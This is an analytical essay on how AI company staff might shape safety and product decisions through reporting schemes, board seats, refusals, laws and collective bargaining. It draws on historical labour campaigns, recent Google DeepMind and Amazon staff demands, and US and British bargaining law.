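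Pilots sometimes resisted the safety measures that followed a report. According to the Air Line Pilots Association, many saw any corrective action, even extra simulator training, as punishment. Unions that could help run reporting programmes could also shut them down. Pilots at American Airlines, Comair and US Airways ended their programmes in disputes over what happened to people who reported. Delta's pilots did the same in December 2006 and returned only in January 2009, after the FAA urged them to.

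Air traffic controllers have a similar programme. Claims Journal's *Federal Air Safety Program Falling Short* (2012) reports that the inspector general thought the programme was collecting data but not using it effectively to improve safety. An official of the controllers' union replied that the programme had fixed many local and systemic problems.

This arrangement should carry over to AI better than most, because it addresses workers' fear of punishment, which doesn't depend on their being in physical danger. A researcher who has misread a safety test has much the same reason to keep quiet as a pilot who has misread an altimeter. Unlike whistleblower laws, which help people who take a concern to the authorities, an agreement like this one makes it routine to admit a mistake. But an AI company and its staff would need to replace the FAA on the committee with an outside body that has enough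 technical knowledge to judge the reports and no personal ties to the company.

### Seats on the board

A seat on the board would bring staff closer to the decision to release a model. The best evidence on such seats comes from Germany, where a supervisory board appoints and monitors the executives. Stock corporations there generally had to reserve a third of the board's seats for workers. A 1994 reform lifted this requirement for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for those formed before 10 August that year. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining) compares companies formed shortly before the reform with those formed shortly after.

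In *Worker Voice and Firm Governance*, Jäger and Schoefer (2026) found that worker directors had no effect on wages, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 4%. Companies with worker directors invested slightly more, if anything, although critics had predicted that workers would use their seats to extract money from the company and that investors would stay away. An earlier version of the study, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2019), found less outsourcing, a moderate shift towards skilled staff and no clear effect on profits.

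Jäger and Schoefer offer several reasons why so little changed. Worker directors are almost always in a minority, and even in the largest German companies, where workers hold half the seats, shareholders have the casting vote. Many European workplaces already consult their staff informally. Strong labour laws and industry-wide bargaining may also deal with problems that worker directors would otherwise take up. In Finland, where companies and workers negotiate the form of representation, a 1991 law was followed by small gains in wages and larger gains in productivity. These arrangements mostly involve sharing information and do little to shift formal power to workers.

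None of these studies measured safety. The German reform also concerned smaller companies and only a third of board seats, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if workers held half the seats at a company the size of Google. The findings weaken the objection that worker directors would scare investors away from an AI company, but also the hope that one or two such directors could stop a release. Worker directors might be more useful for finding out, for example, whether executives had told the board about a failed test, although confidentiality duties could limit what they told colleagues.

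German workers can also elect a works council in any workplace with at least five employees, and about 40% of workers have one. The council shares decisions with management on working hours, leave, monitoring and dismissal procedures. A council with these powers could have contested Meta's recording of its employees' keystrokes, but it would have had no vote on which models the company trained.

### Inspecting the work and refusing it

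Miners had more direct powers than a seat on a board provides. Safety committees at union mines did their own inspections and accompanied government inspectors, and the union's contract with the main employers' association allowed them to shut down a hazardous section in extreme cases. Unions seem to have a similar influence in other industries. *Effects of Unionization on Workplace-Safety Enforcement* (Sojourner and Yang, 2015) compared workplaces where unions had barely won or barely lost elections. Union victories led to more government safety inspections, and a workers' representative was present at a larger share of them.

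In Britain, a recognised union can appoint safety representatives. They may investigate hazards and complaints and inspect the workplace every three months, and any two of them can require the employer to set up a safety committee. A recognised union at Google DeepMind would get these rights without having to bargain for them. But the representatives' job is to protect the staff's health and safety, so they could question the hours people worked before a launch but not demand to see a model's test results. The union would have to negotiate for anything like the miners' power to close a section.

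The legal right to refuse dangerous work is also narrow in the United States. Under a federal regulation that the Supreme Court upheld in 1980, an employer may not punish someone who refuses a task out of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury. This protection applies only if there is no time to call in an inspector and the employee has, where possible, first asked the employer to fix the hazard. The regulation covers danger to the employee who refuses, so it would not protect an engineer who refused work out of fear for the public.

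Other laws also protect workers who act to keep the public safe. American truck drivers may refuse to drive a vehicle if they reasonably fear that its condition could seriously injure them or the public. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects employees who take appropriate steps to protect themselves "or other persons" from a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), an appeal tribunal held that "other persons" includes members of the public. The case concerned a chef who had refused to cook chicken that seemed unfit to eat.

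A law could therefore protect AI staff who refuse work that endangers other people, but the staff would struggle to show that the danger was imminent. The chef's customers might have fallen ill that evening, whereas an AI model might help someone make a weapon months after its release, or never. These laws also don't cover refusals on moral grounds, such as an objection to a military customer.

### Laws that unions won and a rule they fought

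Unions can protect far more people through legislation than through their own contracts. Morantz credits organised labour with an important part in passing the Coal Act of 1969, which led to comprehensive federal safety enforcement in American coal mines. The law covered non-union mines too, so comparing union and non-union mines misses its benefits. Comparing states may capture some of them. Research published by the Scholars Strategy Network (2018) found that higher union membership was associated with fewer workplace deaths across the 50 states between 1992 and 2016, although states differ in ways that are hard to adjust for.

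Nurses' unions campaigned for California's legal limits on the number of patients per nurse. Abraham-Aggarwal and colleagues link these limits to less burnout and fewer injuries among staff. Of the methods here, legislation is the easiest to use against harms to the public, because a law can protect anyone legislators choose and also applies to rival companies.

Unions can also use their political influence against public safety. In 2015 the United Mine Workers, whose safety committees may have saved many miners' lives, sued to overturn the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule to limit carbon dioxide from power stations. The rule would have reduced a danger to the public, but the union expected it to destroy coal jobs. The Supreme Court suspended the rule in 2016, and it never took effect.

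The miners' union was serving its members both times. A union of AI staff would probably find it easier to support a rule requiring more testing, which would create work for its members, than one that shut down their projects.

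## Workers who tried to control what their employers built

Miners and nurses organised largely over their own working conditions. Other workers have objected to the product or the customer, even when the work did them no harm. AI company staff who oppose a military contract or a new model are doing much the same, so these disputes are a closer guide for them than accident rates. The famous cases are a skewed sample, though, because people remember campaigns that won or failed dramatically and forget petitions that managers ignored.

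### The atomic scientists

The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, according to the Department of Energy. Many of them did not know what they were making. At the project's laboratory in Chicago, some of the scientists who did know began to question the bomb's use in the spring of 1945. They had feared that Germany would build one first, and Germany had now surrendered.

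*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb to representatives of other nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The seven scientists based their case mainly on the arms race they expected. They argued that secrecy could not hold back countries that already understood the basic physics, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for any international agreement. They thought rivals might catch up with the United States in three or four years, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

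The government's scientific advisers, including Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, rejected the proposal and said they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Leo Szilard, one of the seven, then started a petition. Szilard (1945), in *A Petition to the President of the United States*, asked President Truman not to use atomic bombs unless Japan had refused to surrender after seeing detailed peace terms. Seventy people signed the final version.

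Truman never saw the petition. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) describes how it spread quickly at Oak Ridge, the project's site in Tennessee, until the military stopped it on security grounds. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded the physicist Edward Teller not to circulate it. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, insisted that the petition go through official channels and passed it on only in August, when an assistant to the secretary of war filed it as secret. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", probably to retaliate against them. Few signers worked on weapons after the war, because many could not get security clearance and others no longer wanted to.

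The petition contained no threat to stop work. It was dated 17 July, the day after the first successful test. By then the army had its bomb and no longer needed the Chicago scientists' cooperation to use it.

The scientists did far better after the war, when they could speak in public and lobby Congress. In October 1945 the administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have given the military a large role in atomic energy and set heavy penalties for disclosing information. Garisto recounts that the four main laboratories sent representatives to Washington to meet senators three times a week. The scientists' new federation had a small office and one secretary, but it had powerful allies. The National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* lists the League of Women Voters, the Farm Bureau and the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a union federation, among the supporters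 of civilian control. Truman withdrew his support for the May-Johnson bill before the end of November. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 put research and weapons production under a commission of five civilians.

The Franck Report became part of this campaign. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes how one of the scientists who wrote the report had it declassified in early 1946, and how censors removed several sentences that contained no technical secrets. One of these sentences warned that other nations might come to see the United States as a new Germany.

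Some of the victory did not last. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, late changes to the bill added severe penalties for sharing nuclear secrets, and from Eisenhower's presidency onward the military held nearly every weapon. The scientists' larger aim, international control, failed when the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on terms. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. Truman ordered its development three months later. Mason (2024) notes in *Thoughts on the H-Bomb Decision, Oppenheimer’s Loyalty/Security Hearing* that the recommendation counted against Oppenheimer in 1954, when the commission revoked his security clearance.

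Like the atomic scientists, AI researchers face the argument that they are in a race with rivals, and some believe they understand a danger better than the public does. They are freer to say so than scientists were in wartime. But one government owned the whole American atomic programme, so a single law could change who ran it. A law on frontier AI would have to govern several competing companies and would not reach their rivals abroad. The 1946 Act settled who controlled the bomb but set no limit on how many bombs the country could build.

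### A day without research at MIT

In December 1968, 50 senior professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signed a statement against the misuse of science. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Founding Document* (1968) records that the heads of biology, chemistry and physics were among the signatories. The professors had lost confidence in the government over Vietnam and wanted research to turn away from weapons. They and a group of students planned to stop research on 4 March 1969.

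The students were more willing than the professors to call it a strike. According to Inside Higher Ed, the faculty settled on a one-day stoppage with public discussions. They also persuaded the university to endorse the day, which, as the history website Bunk points out, took away most of a strike's force. A faculty paper from that February, MIT (1969), records the organisers' assurance that the action was not directed against the university. The university was under very little pressure from a stoppage that it had approved and that made no demand of it.

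About half of MIT's 7,400 students took part in the discussions, The Michigan Daily reported, and many other campuses held events. Some scientists were openly hostile, and at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, 80 of the 1,200 worked double shifts to make up for the lost research. Physics Today reported that 18 MIT professors supported the discussions but objected to the stoppage.

The day did not end any military project. Its longest-lasting result was the professors' organisation, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which had 80,000 members and 130 staff by 2009, according to Physics Today's *In profile* (2009). Protests at MIT continued, and in 1973 the university spun off the laboratory that designed guidance systems for missiles, which carried on with that work as an independent company. An AI company under similar pressure could move a disputed contract to a subsidiary or a partner.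 That would satisfy a demand that the company stop doing the work itself, but the customer would still get the same system.

### Polaroid and the passbooks

In 1970 Caroline Hunter, a chemist at Polaroid, and Ken Williams, a photographer there, discovered that South Africa was using the company's instant cameras to take photos for passbooks. Black South Africans had to carry these documents, which controlled where they could live and work. Polaroid could easily replace both employees, so they had little leverage of their own.

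They founded the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement and on 8 October made three demands, which Science for the People's *Actions at Polaroid* reprints. Polaroid was to leave South Africa completely, announce this in the United States and South Africa at the same time, and give its South African profits to African liberation groups. The company refused, and on 27 October the movement called for a worldwide boycott of its products.

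Collective Action in Tech, an archive of protests by technology workers, records that Polaroid put the workers under surveillance, threatened them and ran a publicity campaign to repair its image. It also fired Hunter. The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid* reported the company's own figures, which showed that its equipment had produced 20% of the passbook photographs taken in 1970. In January 1971 Polaroid promised to stop sales to the South African government but kept its other business there, arguing that it could do more good by staying. After a year of the boycott, the Polaroid Revolutionary Workers Movement (1971) claimed to have cost the company $15 million in sales, though it had an interest in reporting a large figure.

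Polaroid left in 1977, after the Boston Globe reported that its local distributor had secretly kept supplying the government. By then the boycott movement had spread far beyond Polaroid. Democracy Now! (2013) names General Motors and Barclays among its later targets. The two employees started the boycott movement, but nobody can say how much they contributed to Polaroid's departure.

Of all these cases, Polaroid's is the most like present disputes over AI and surveillance. A government was using an ordinary commercial product to control people, and staff found out by accident. Like Polaroid, AI companies with millions of individual subscribers are open to a boycott. The distributor's role is also relevant to organisers, because AI companies sell their models through cloud providers as well as directly. A promise to refuse a customer is therefore worth little unless it covers resellers and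 somebody checks that it is kept.

### Building sites and jet engines

The builders' labourers of Sydney had much more control over the work. In June 1971 residents were trying to save Kelly's Bush, bushland on the city's harbour, from a housing development. They turned to the New South Wales Builders Labourers' Federation, whose members would have had to clear the land. The union, which had around 11,000 members according to the National Museum of Australia's *Battlers for Kelly's Bush*, forbade them to work on the site. When the developer, A.V. Jennings, proposed to use non-union labour, the union threatened to leave another Jennings building half finished forever, "as a monument to Kelly's Bush". Jennings gave way, and the land is now a public reserve.

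Residents elsewhere soon asked for similar "green bans". According to the IWW, a radical international union, the labourers imposed a ban only after the people concerned had held an enthusiastic public meeting. This partly answered the complaint that nobody had elected the labourers to plan the city. Hogg estimates in *Green Bans Forever* that the bans stopped A$3 billion of development on more than forty projects. Critics said the bans were putting builders out of work, and Hogg found the press consistently hostile.

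In 1974 and 1975 the union's federal leadership took over the New South Wales branch and stopped the green bans. Commons Library's *Green Bans Timeline* (2011) notes that some of the sites survived because they had gained longer-term protection by other means. The state passed a heritage law in 1977.

The Chilean air force used British-built Hawker Hunter jets in the coup that brought General Pinochet to power in September 1973. Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* (2018) reports that by then only one plant in the world serviced the jets' engines, the Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, near Glasgow. The workers' union meeting there condemned the coup within days. When four engines arrived from Chile in April 1974, an inspector noticed the customer's name in the paperwork and the workers refused to touch them.

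Accounts differ on how the boycott ended. The Herald (2018) reports that the workers refused for four years, until the engines disappeared from the factory overnight in 1978. Workers' Liberty, a socialist group, writes that managers, the Labour government and union officials eventually forced the workers to give in, but that the workers left bolts loose and stored the engines outside without protection from corrosion. The effect in Chile is also uncertain. The boldest claim is the title of Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years* (2015). The dispute began over four engines, so the claim can be true only if many other aircraft also went without servicing because no other plant could do it. The workers did not know for decades whether they had achieved anything. In 2015, Chile awarded three of them its highest honour for foreign civilians.

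Neither group could count on the law. In *BBC v Hearn* (1977), for instance, an English court stopped broadcasting staff from blocking a transmission to South Africa.

### A plan for other products

Lucas Aerospace, a British maker of aircraft components, announced job cuts in 1974. About half its output went to military contracts, according to MayDay Rooms' *Lucas Plan*. A committee of shop stewards, the workers' elected union representatives, set out to show what else the factories could make. International Socialism reports that the committee represented all 13,000 workers at the company's 17 British sites.

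The stewards at Lucas Aerospace first wrote to academics and got about half a dozen suggestions. They then asked their own colleagues and got more than 150, according to a speaker in the parliamentary debate recorded in Hansard's *Lucas Aerospace*. The plan they published in January 1976 included wind turbines and hybrid power packs, with market analysis and an account of the skills and machinery available. Its stated aims were to protect jobs and to make sure some of the new products were socially useful.

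The Lucas stewards took three years to get a meeting with management about their plan. The company never adopted it, and MayDay Rooms concludes that the Labour government and the unions could not put enough pressure on managers. Wind turbines and hybrid engines both became large industries, so poor ideas were not the obstacle. The difficulty was that the stewards needed managers to invest in products the managers had not chosen, whereas the builders could stop a development by staying away from the site.

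AI staff who want more spending on safety research, or a slower schedule, are in the stewards' position. Their one advantage is that a few engineers can build working software without a factory, which may be enough to demonstrate a new safety test. But they can't redirect a company this way, because training a frontier model takes computing power that only executives can allocate.

### Hollywood's contract on AI

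The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents film and television writers, went on strike against the major American studios in 2023. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the union originally demanded that AI not write or rewrite scripts or serve as source material, and that the studios not train AI on the writers' work. The strike lasted 148 days, according to DLA Piper (2023), and actors were on strike for part of that time. Michigan Public (2023) reports that 99% of voting members approved the resulting contract.

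The writers won binding terms, though less than they had asked for. According to WGA (2023), Article 72 of the agreement lets a studio give a writer an AI-generated script to rewrite. The studio must disclose where the script came from and pay the writer at least the minimum for a full screenplay, plus the extra sum due when a writer starts with no assigned material. A studio therefore saves nothing on these minimum payments by starting from an AI draft. The AI text does not count as source material when the union decides who gets the writing credit. The studio also may not require a writer to use a program such as ChatGPT to write a script.

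The article did not ban training AI on scripts, and both sides reserved their legal rights on that question. The studios agreed to meet the union at least twice a year, if asked, to discuss how they were using AI. The next contract, summarised in WGA (2026), keeps all these protections until May 2030. It also requires studios to notify the union in writing when they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system. The union can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment, but cannot refuse it.

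This agreement shows that a contract can limit how companies use AI and that the limits can survive a renewal. But the writers were bargaining over their own jobs, pay and credit, which are ordinary subjects for a union, and did not try to decide what kinds of film the studios could make. The closest equivalent at an AI company would be a rule about using AI to do the staff's own work, and a rule about military customers would be a much larger step. The major studios also negotiated jointly with the writers, so no studio could gain an advantage over the others by rejecting the terms, whereas AI staff have no such arrangement with their employers.

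### What made the difference

| Campaign | Could the employer replace the workers? | Did they control something physical? | Outside support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's petition, 1945 | With difficulty | No | None, because of secrecy | No effect |
| Civilian control, 1945–46 | With difficulty | No | Civic groups, unions, Congress | A law, with concessions to the military |
| MIT, 1969 | With difficulty | Only for a day | Other campuses | A lasting organisation |
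| Polaroid, from 1970 | Easily | No | Customers, anti-apartheid groups | Withdrawal after seven years |
| Green bans, 1971–75 | Easily, one at a time | Yes | Residents | Many sites saved |
| East Kilbride, 1974–78 | With difficulty | Yes | Chile solidarity groups | Engines idle for up to four years |
| Lucas Aerospace, 1976 | Management wanted fewer of them | Yes, but this could not force investment | Some politicians | Plan rejected |
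| Hollywood writers, 2023 | With difficulty, as a group | No | Striking actors | A binding contract |

Being hard to replace mattered less than AI researchers might hope. The Chicago scientists were among the most skilled people in the world, but they had no effect on the use of the bomb. The labourers were individually easy to replace, yet they held up billions of dollars of construction. They were organised across the city, so a developer who defied them on one site could expect trouble on the next. Workers with scarce skills have leverage only if they are prepared to refuse work while their employer still needs them.

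Workers with physical control over the work got the fastest results. The builders and the engine workers could stop work as soon as they decided to, without persuading anyone else. Campaigners without that power depended on outsiders and usually had to wait. Pressure from Polaroid's customers took years to have an effect. The atomic scientists turned Truman against the May-Johnson bill in only about two months, but few groups of workers have had so much public prestige or such a receptive Congress. Having friends in government did not guarantee success for the Lucas stewards, who had met Tony Benn, then the industry minister, in 1974 and campaigned entirely under a Labour government.

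Gains written into a law or a contract have lasted longest. The green bans ended when new people took over the union branch, and the engines left East Kilbride as soon as someone could move them. By contrast, the Hollywood terms outlived their first contract, and a civilian department still builds America's nuclear weapons under a system that descends from the 1946 Act.

### Copies and other offices

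The two groups that stopped work most directly had the advantage that their employers could not move the work elsewhere. Kelly's Bush was in one place, and no other factory could overhaul the engines. A trained AI model, however, is a set of files that a company can copy to another data centre at little cost. If engineers in London refuse to adapt a model for an army, managers can give the task to colleagues in California. Another company may also take the contract, as happened after Google gave up Project Maven.

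Timing also matters more for software. Jet engines need regular overhauls, so the workers at East Kilbride could refuse to service engines from aircraft that Chile had bought years before. A model does not wear out, although customers will want improvements. Staff therefore have the most leverage before training is complete, while the company still needs people who can keep a very large training run going. After that, a refusal to work may delay the next version but has little effect on the current one. The Chicago scientists were at a similar stage when they petitioned, a day after the first atomic bomb test.

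AI depends on physical infrastructure that researchers do not control. Construction workers build the data centres and technicians maintain them, and American building unions currently want more of them built. Many customers can reach a model only through the company's servers, so executives can cut off a customer at once. An engineer who did this without permission would be much closer to committing sabotage than to refusing work.

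A contract or a law is less exposed to this problem because it can bind the company wherever the work is done. The studios cannot escape Article 72 by running an AI program in a different building. AI staff who want to control how a model is used would need similar terms, and would have to be careful about which company signs them. An agreement that bound only Google DeepMind's British operation could leave the rest of Google free to do the same work in another country.

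## Choosing demands and knowing what an employer must negotiate

The Hollywood writers could make the studios negotiate over AI because they were bargaining about their own pay and credit. AI staff have asked for many things that have little to do with their own pay, and employers in the US and Britain can legally refuse to discuss some of them. A demand is also of little use if nobody can tell whether the company has met it.

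### What AI staff have asked for

The longest list of demands comes from Google DeepMind's London staff, who sought union recognition in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reports that they wanted Google to restore its promise not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google had published the promise after the protests over Project Maven in 2018 and quietly removed it from its website in February 2025. The staff also asked for an independent ethics oversight body and the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google's Pentagon AI Deal* also lists stronger protection for whistleblowers among the demands.

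Some of their demands concerned their own jobs. The Verge's report quotes a call for negotiations over uses of AI that "materially affect our roles, workloads, or job security". One employee quoted in WIRED's *Google DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Over Military AI Deals* expected a recognised union to seek some assurance about layoffs due to automation. The employee also expected it to ask Google to be more open about how customers will use its AI and to end its contract with the Israeli military.

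Other Google staff have petitioned on single issues. In April 2026 hundreds of AI researchers urged the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to keep Google's AI out of classified US defence work, according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *4,500 Google employees sign petition demanding layoff protections* (2026) covers a July petition about job security. Young (2026), in *More than 500 Google workers petition over schools Search rule*, describes a November request that Google let schools switch off AI features without losing Search. The layoff petition had by far the most signers. Job security may have the widest appeal, but union leaders from across the country also helped with that petition.

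Amazon employees made broader demands in an open letter to their chief executive, Andy Jassy, in November 2025. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published it with the job titles, but not the names, of 1,235 employees, and counted another 4,034 supporters outside the company. The signers objected to an "all-costs-justified, warp-speed approach to AI development". They wanted Amazon to run every data centre on additional, local renewable energy around the clock, to stop building custom AI tools that help oil and gas companies drill faster, and to publish a detailed plan for meeting its climate commitments. They also proposed working groups of non-managers that would have a say in how Amazon used AI and in AI-related layoffs and hiring freezes. Finally, they wanted Amazon not to supply AI for violence, surveillance or mass deportation.

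Fewer than one in a thousand Amazon employees had signed the letter, since the company employed about 1.53 million people at the time (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). The signers ranged from Whole Foods cashiers to IT support technicians, so the letter is weak evidence of what the people who build Amazon's models think. Amazon told Paoli that the claim that it had abandoned its climate commitments was "categorically false", and pointed to its investments in more than 600 renewable energy projects. This reply addresses the general accusation but not the specific demand, because a company can pay for hundreds of wind and solar farms and still run a data centre on gas at night.

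### Which demands staff could check

The table lists the main demands from the easiest to check to the hardest. The order is a judgement, and careful drafting could make some demands easier to check.

| Demand | Staff who made it | Source | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let schools switch off AI in Search | Google | Young | A school tries the setting |
| Protection from layoffs | Google | ABC7 San Francisco | Staff compare dismissals with the agreed terms |
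| A personal right to refuse projects | Google DeepMind | Fortune | Staff who refuse see what happens to their pay and duties |
| Renewable energy around the clock | Amazon | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | An auditor compares power use with local supply, hour by hour |
| Working groups of non-managers | Amazon | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | Members know which decisions managers brought to them |
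| Independent ethics oversight | Google DeepMind | Fortune | Staff can read the body's rules but cannot see what executives withhold from it |
| Disclosure of how customers use AI | Google DeepMind | WIRED | Staff can check what the company publishes but may not notice what it leaves out |
| No AI for weapons or surveillance | Google DeepMind, Amazon | Fortune, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | Someone needs access to contracts and records of use |
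| No classified military work | Google | Bloomberg | Only people with security clearance can see the work |
| A slower pace | Amazon | Amazon Employees for Climate Justice | Nobody can check until both sides agree on a measure |

Some of these demands depend on others. An engineer cannot refuse to work for a customer without knowing who the customer is, so a right to refuse requires some disclosure. This is a particular problem with classified work. By May 2026 the Pentagon had announced agreements to put AI from Google and six other companies on classified military networks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

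A DeepMind employee concedes in ZNetwork's *AI Workers Against the War Machine* that modern models work well in settings far from those they were trained for, so an army may find a use for a system whose engineers never had military use in mind. A right to refuse would therefore help staff asked to adapt a model for a particular customer. It would help those who train the general model much less, because they would have to refuse nearly all their work.

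A demand to slow down is hard to check mainly because it is vague. Staff could instead ask for a minimum number of weeks between the end of training and release, or for a rule that testers must finish certain tests first. Either would leave dated records, which a safety team could compare with the release date.

### What American employers must negotiate

The National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to bargain in good faith with a union that a majority of the bargaining unit has chosen. Without such a union, staff can petition about anything, but the employer has no duty to bargain with them. The duty covers "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment", which lawyers call mandatory subjects. The employer must meet the union to discuss these subjects, give it the information it needs and consider its proposals in good faith, but does not have to agree. If talks deadlock,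 the union may strike and the employer may impose its final offer.

Any other lawful matter is a permissive subject. The Supreme Court drew this distinction in *NLRB v. Borg-Warner* (1958), which Open Casebook's *Subjects of Bargaining* reprints. Either side may propose a term on a permissive subject, and the term is enforceable if both accept it, but neither side may make it a condition of signing the contract. Justice Harlan, who dissented in part, did not see how a party could be free to propose a term but not to insist on it, and he pointed out that the rule would restrict unions too. A union at an AI company could probably offer to accept a smaller pay rise in return for a ban on weapons work, but it could not refuse to sign a contract that lacked the ban.

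In *Fibreboard Paper Products v. NLRB* (1964), the Court applied the duty to bargain to a company's decision to subcontract work. Fibreboard had replaced the maintenance staff at a Californian plant with a contractor's employees, hoping to save about $225,000 a year. The justices held that it should have bargained first, because the same work continued in the same plant and the company had invested no new capital. They also upheld an order to reinstate the workers with back pay. An AI company that replaced its unionised model testers with agency staff doing the same tests would probably have the same duty.

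Justice Stewart agreed with the result but worried about how far the duty to bargain might extend. In a separate opinion joined by two other justices, Stewart wrote that "what shall be produced" and how to invest capital were much larger questions than this kind of subcontracting. Stewart thought employers had no duty to bargain over decisions at the "core of entrepreneurial control", even if people lost their jobs as a result.

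The case closest to a dispute over an AI company's customers is the US Supreme Court's *First National Maintenance Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1981). First National Maintenance supplied cleaners to a nursing home in Brooklyn and was losing money on the contract. When the home would not raise its fee, the company ended the contract and dismissed about 35 people with three days' notice. Their newly elected union asked for a delay to negotiate, and the company refused.

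The Court held that the company had no duty to bargain over its decision to drop the customer. It explained that choices about advertising, financing and "product type and design" affect employment only indirectly. Work rules, production quotas and the order of layoffs are almost entirely about employment, so an employer must bargain over them. Closing part of a business falls between the two, because it eliminates jobs but the employer may do it for reasons unrelated to employment. For decisions like that, the Court required bargaining only where the benefit to labour relations outweighed the burden on the business. It found the burden greater here, because managers may need speed and secrecy and a union could use compulsory talks to cause delay.

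First National Maintenance still had to bargain over the effects of its decision, such as severance pay. Similarly, if an AI company took on a military contract, a recognised union could probably insist on negotiating over any new security vetting or night shifts for its members. The company would probably not have to negotiate over its choice of customer or which model to build.

Lawyers have disagreed about the 1981 ruling from the start. Justice Brennan, joined by Justice Marshall, objected in dissent that the majority's test considered only management's interests. Scribner (1982) pointed out in *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* that the decision overturned a long-standing Labor Board policy of requiring employers to bargain over partial closures.

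The law on automation is also unsettled. Stewart would have left investment in labour-saving machinery to managers, but the majority in 1981 expressly left the question of automation open. So it is unclear whether an AI company would have to bargain before replacing engineers with its own model, although it would have to bargain over the effects on those who lost their jobs. Unions have nonetheless used collective bargaining to limit surveillance and to protect members whose jobs AI might displace, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*.

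### What British employers must negotiate

British law has one test for what an employer must negotiate and another for when a union may lawfully call a strike. If the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), which decides disputed claims for recognition, orders a company to recognise a union, the company must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. This duty is much narrower than the American one, though the two sides can agree to cover more.

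Google DeepMind has relied on the short list of subjects that the law requires employers to negotiate. Alliance News reports that in May 2026 the company told AFP it had declined to recognise the unions "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday". According to Steinhorn, it now argues that staff cannot negotiate over which contracts and technologies they work on. The law would not force the company to discuss these subjects, but it is free to do so.

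Workers can lawfully strike over a wider range of subjects than compulsory bargaining covers. A union that organises a strike usually induces its members to break their employment contracts, so the employer could ask a court to stop the strike and award damages. The law protects the union if it follows the rules on ballots and notice and acts in a trade dispute. A trade dispute is one between workers and their own employer that relates "wholly or mainly" to certain matters, including terms and conditions of employment, the division of duties between workers, dismissal and discipline.

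*British Broadcasting Corporation v Hearn* (1977) shows how much the wording of a demand can matter. The BBC was about to broadcast the Cup Final via a satellite whose signal South Africa could receive. Union members threatened not to transmit it, following their union's policy of opposing apartheid. The Court of Appeal decided that this was not a trade dispute, because the union had not asked for any change to its members' terms of employment.

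Lord Denning, one of the judges, said the union could have asked the BBC for a contract clause saying that "our members are not bound to take part in any broadcast" that viewers could watch in South Africa. If the BBC had refused to accept the clause or to negotiate about it, he said, that might have been a trade dispute. The political objection would have been the same, but the union would have been asking to change its members' duties instead of what the BBC broadcast. Denning also thought that "terms and conditions" included understandings that both sides followed in practice but had never written into the contract.

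It is doubtful how far a union could rely on this advice now. In 1977 a dispute needed only to be "connected with" terms and conditions or another listed matter, but Parliament introduced the stricter "wholly or mainly" test in 1982. In 1983, in *Mercury Communications v Scott-Garner*, the Court of Appeal considered British Telecom engineers' refusal to connect a new private rival to the telephone network. Their union said it feared for their jobs, but the judges thought the dispute was mainly about the government's policy of opening the industry to competition. Lord Cross had already questioned Denning's approach when the House of Lords decided *Universe Tankships v International Transport Workers Federation*. He said a union could not turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute by insisting that the employer write the union's demand into employment contracts.

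A later House of Lords decision is more helpful to AI staff. In *P v National Association of Schoolmasters/Union of Women Teachers* (2003), teachers had refused to teach a disruptive pupil whom their school had to take back. The judges accepted that this was a trade dispute because it concerned what the school could require the teachers to do. An engineer who refused to adapt a model for a weapon could make the same argument. But the teachers were objecting to conditions in their own classrooms, whereas the engineer would be objecting to harm to strangers. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about which of these cases a court would follow.

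### "No autonomous weapons" written three ways

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. Staff who do not want their company to help build such weapons could write the demand as a company policy, a personal right or a term about workload and retraining.

**As a company policy**, it might read, "The company will not supply its models for use in autonomous weapons." Only this version would keep the model out of the weapon, but it has the least legal support. In the United States it is probably a permissive subject, so the company could refuse to discuss it and the union could not insist. In Britain it falls outside pay, hours and holidays, and a court would probably treat a strike over it as a dispute about the company's business or about politics. The company could still agree to it voluntarily.

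A demand about autonomous weapons might be written as a **personal right to refuse**: "No employee has to work on autonomous weapons, and the company will not penalise anyone who declines." An American union would have a good argument that this is a mandatory subject of bargaining, because it concerns assignments and discipline, which are close to the work rules the Supreme Court mentioned in 1981. The Court also noted that employers had been required to bargain over contract clauses about race discrimination, so workers' moral reasons for wanting a term do not in themselves exempt the employer from bargaining over it. The company would reply that refusals by scarce staff can amount to a veto over what it sells, so the union's case would be stronger if the clause included a notice period. No American court appears to have settled the question.

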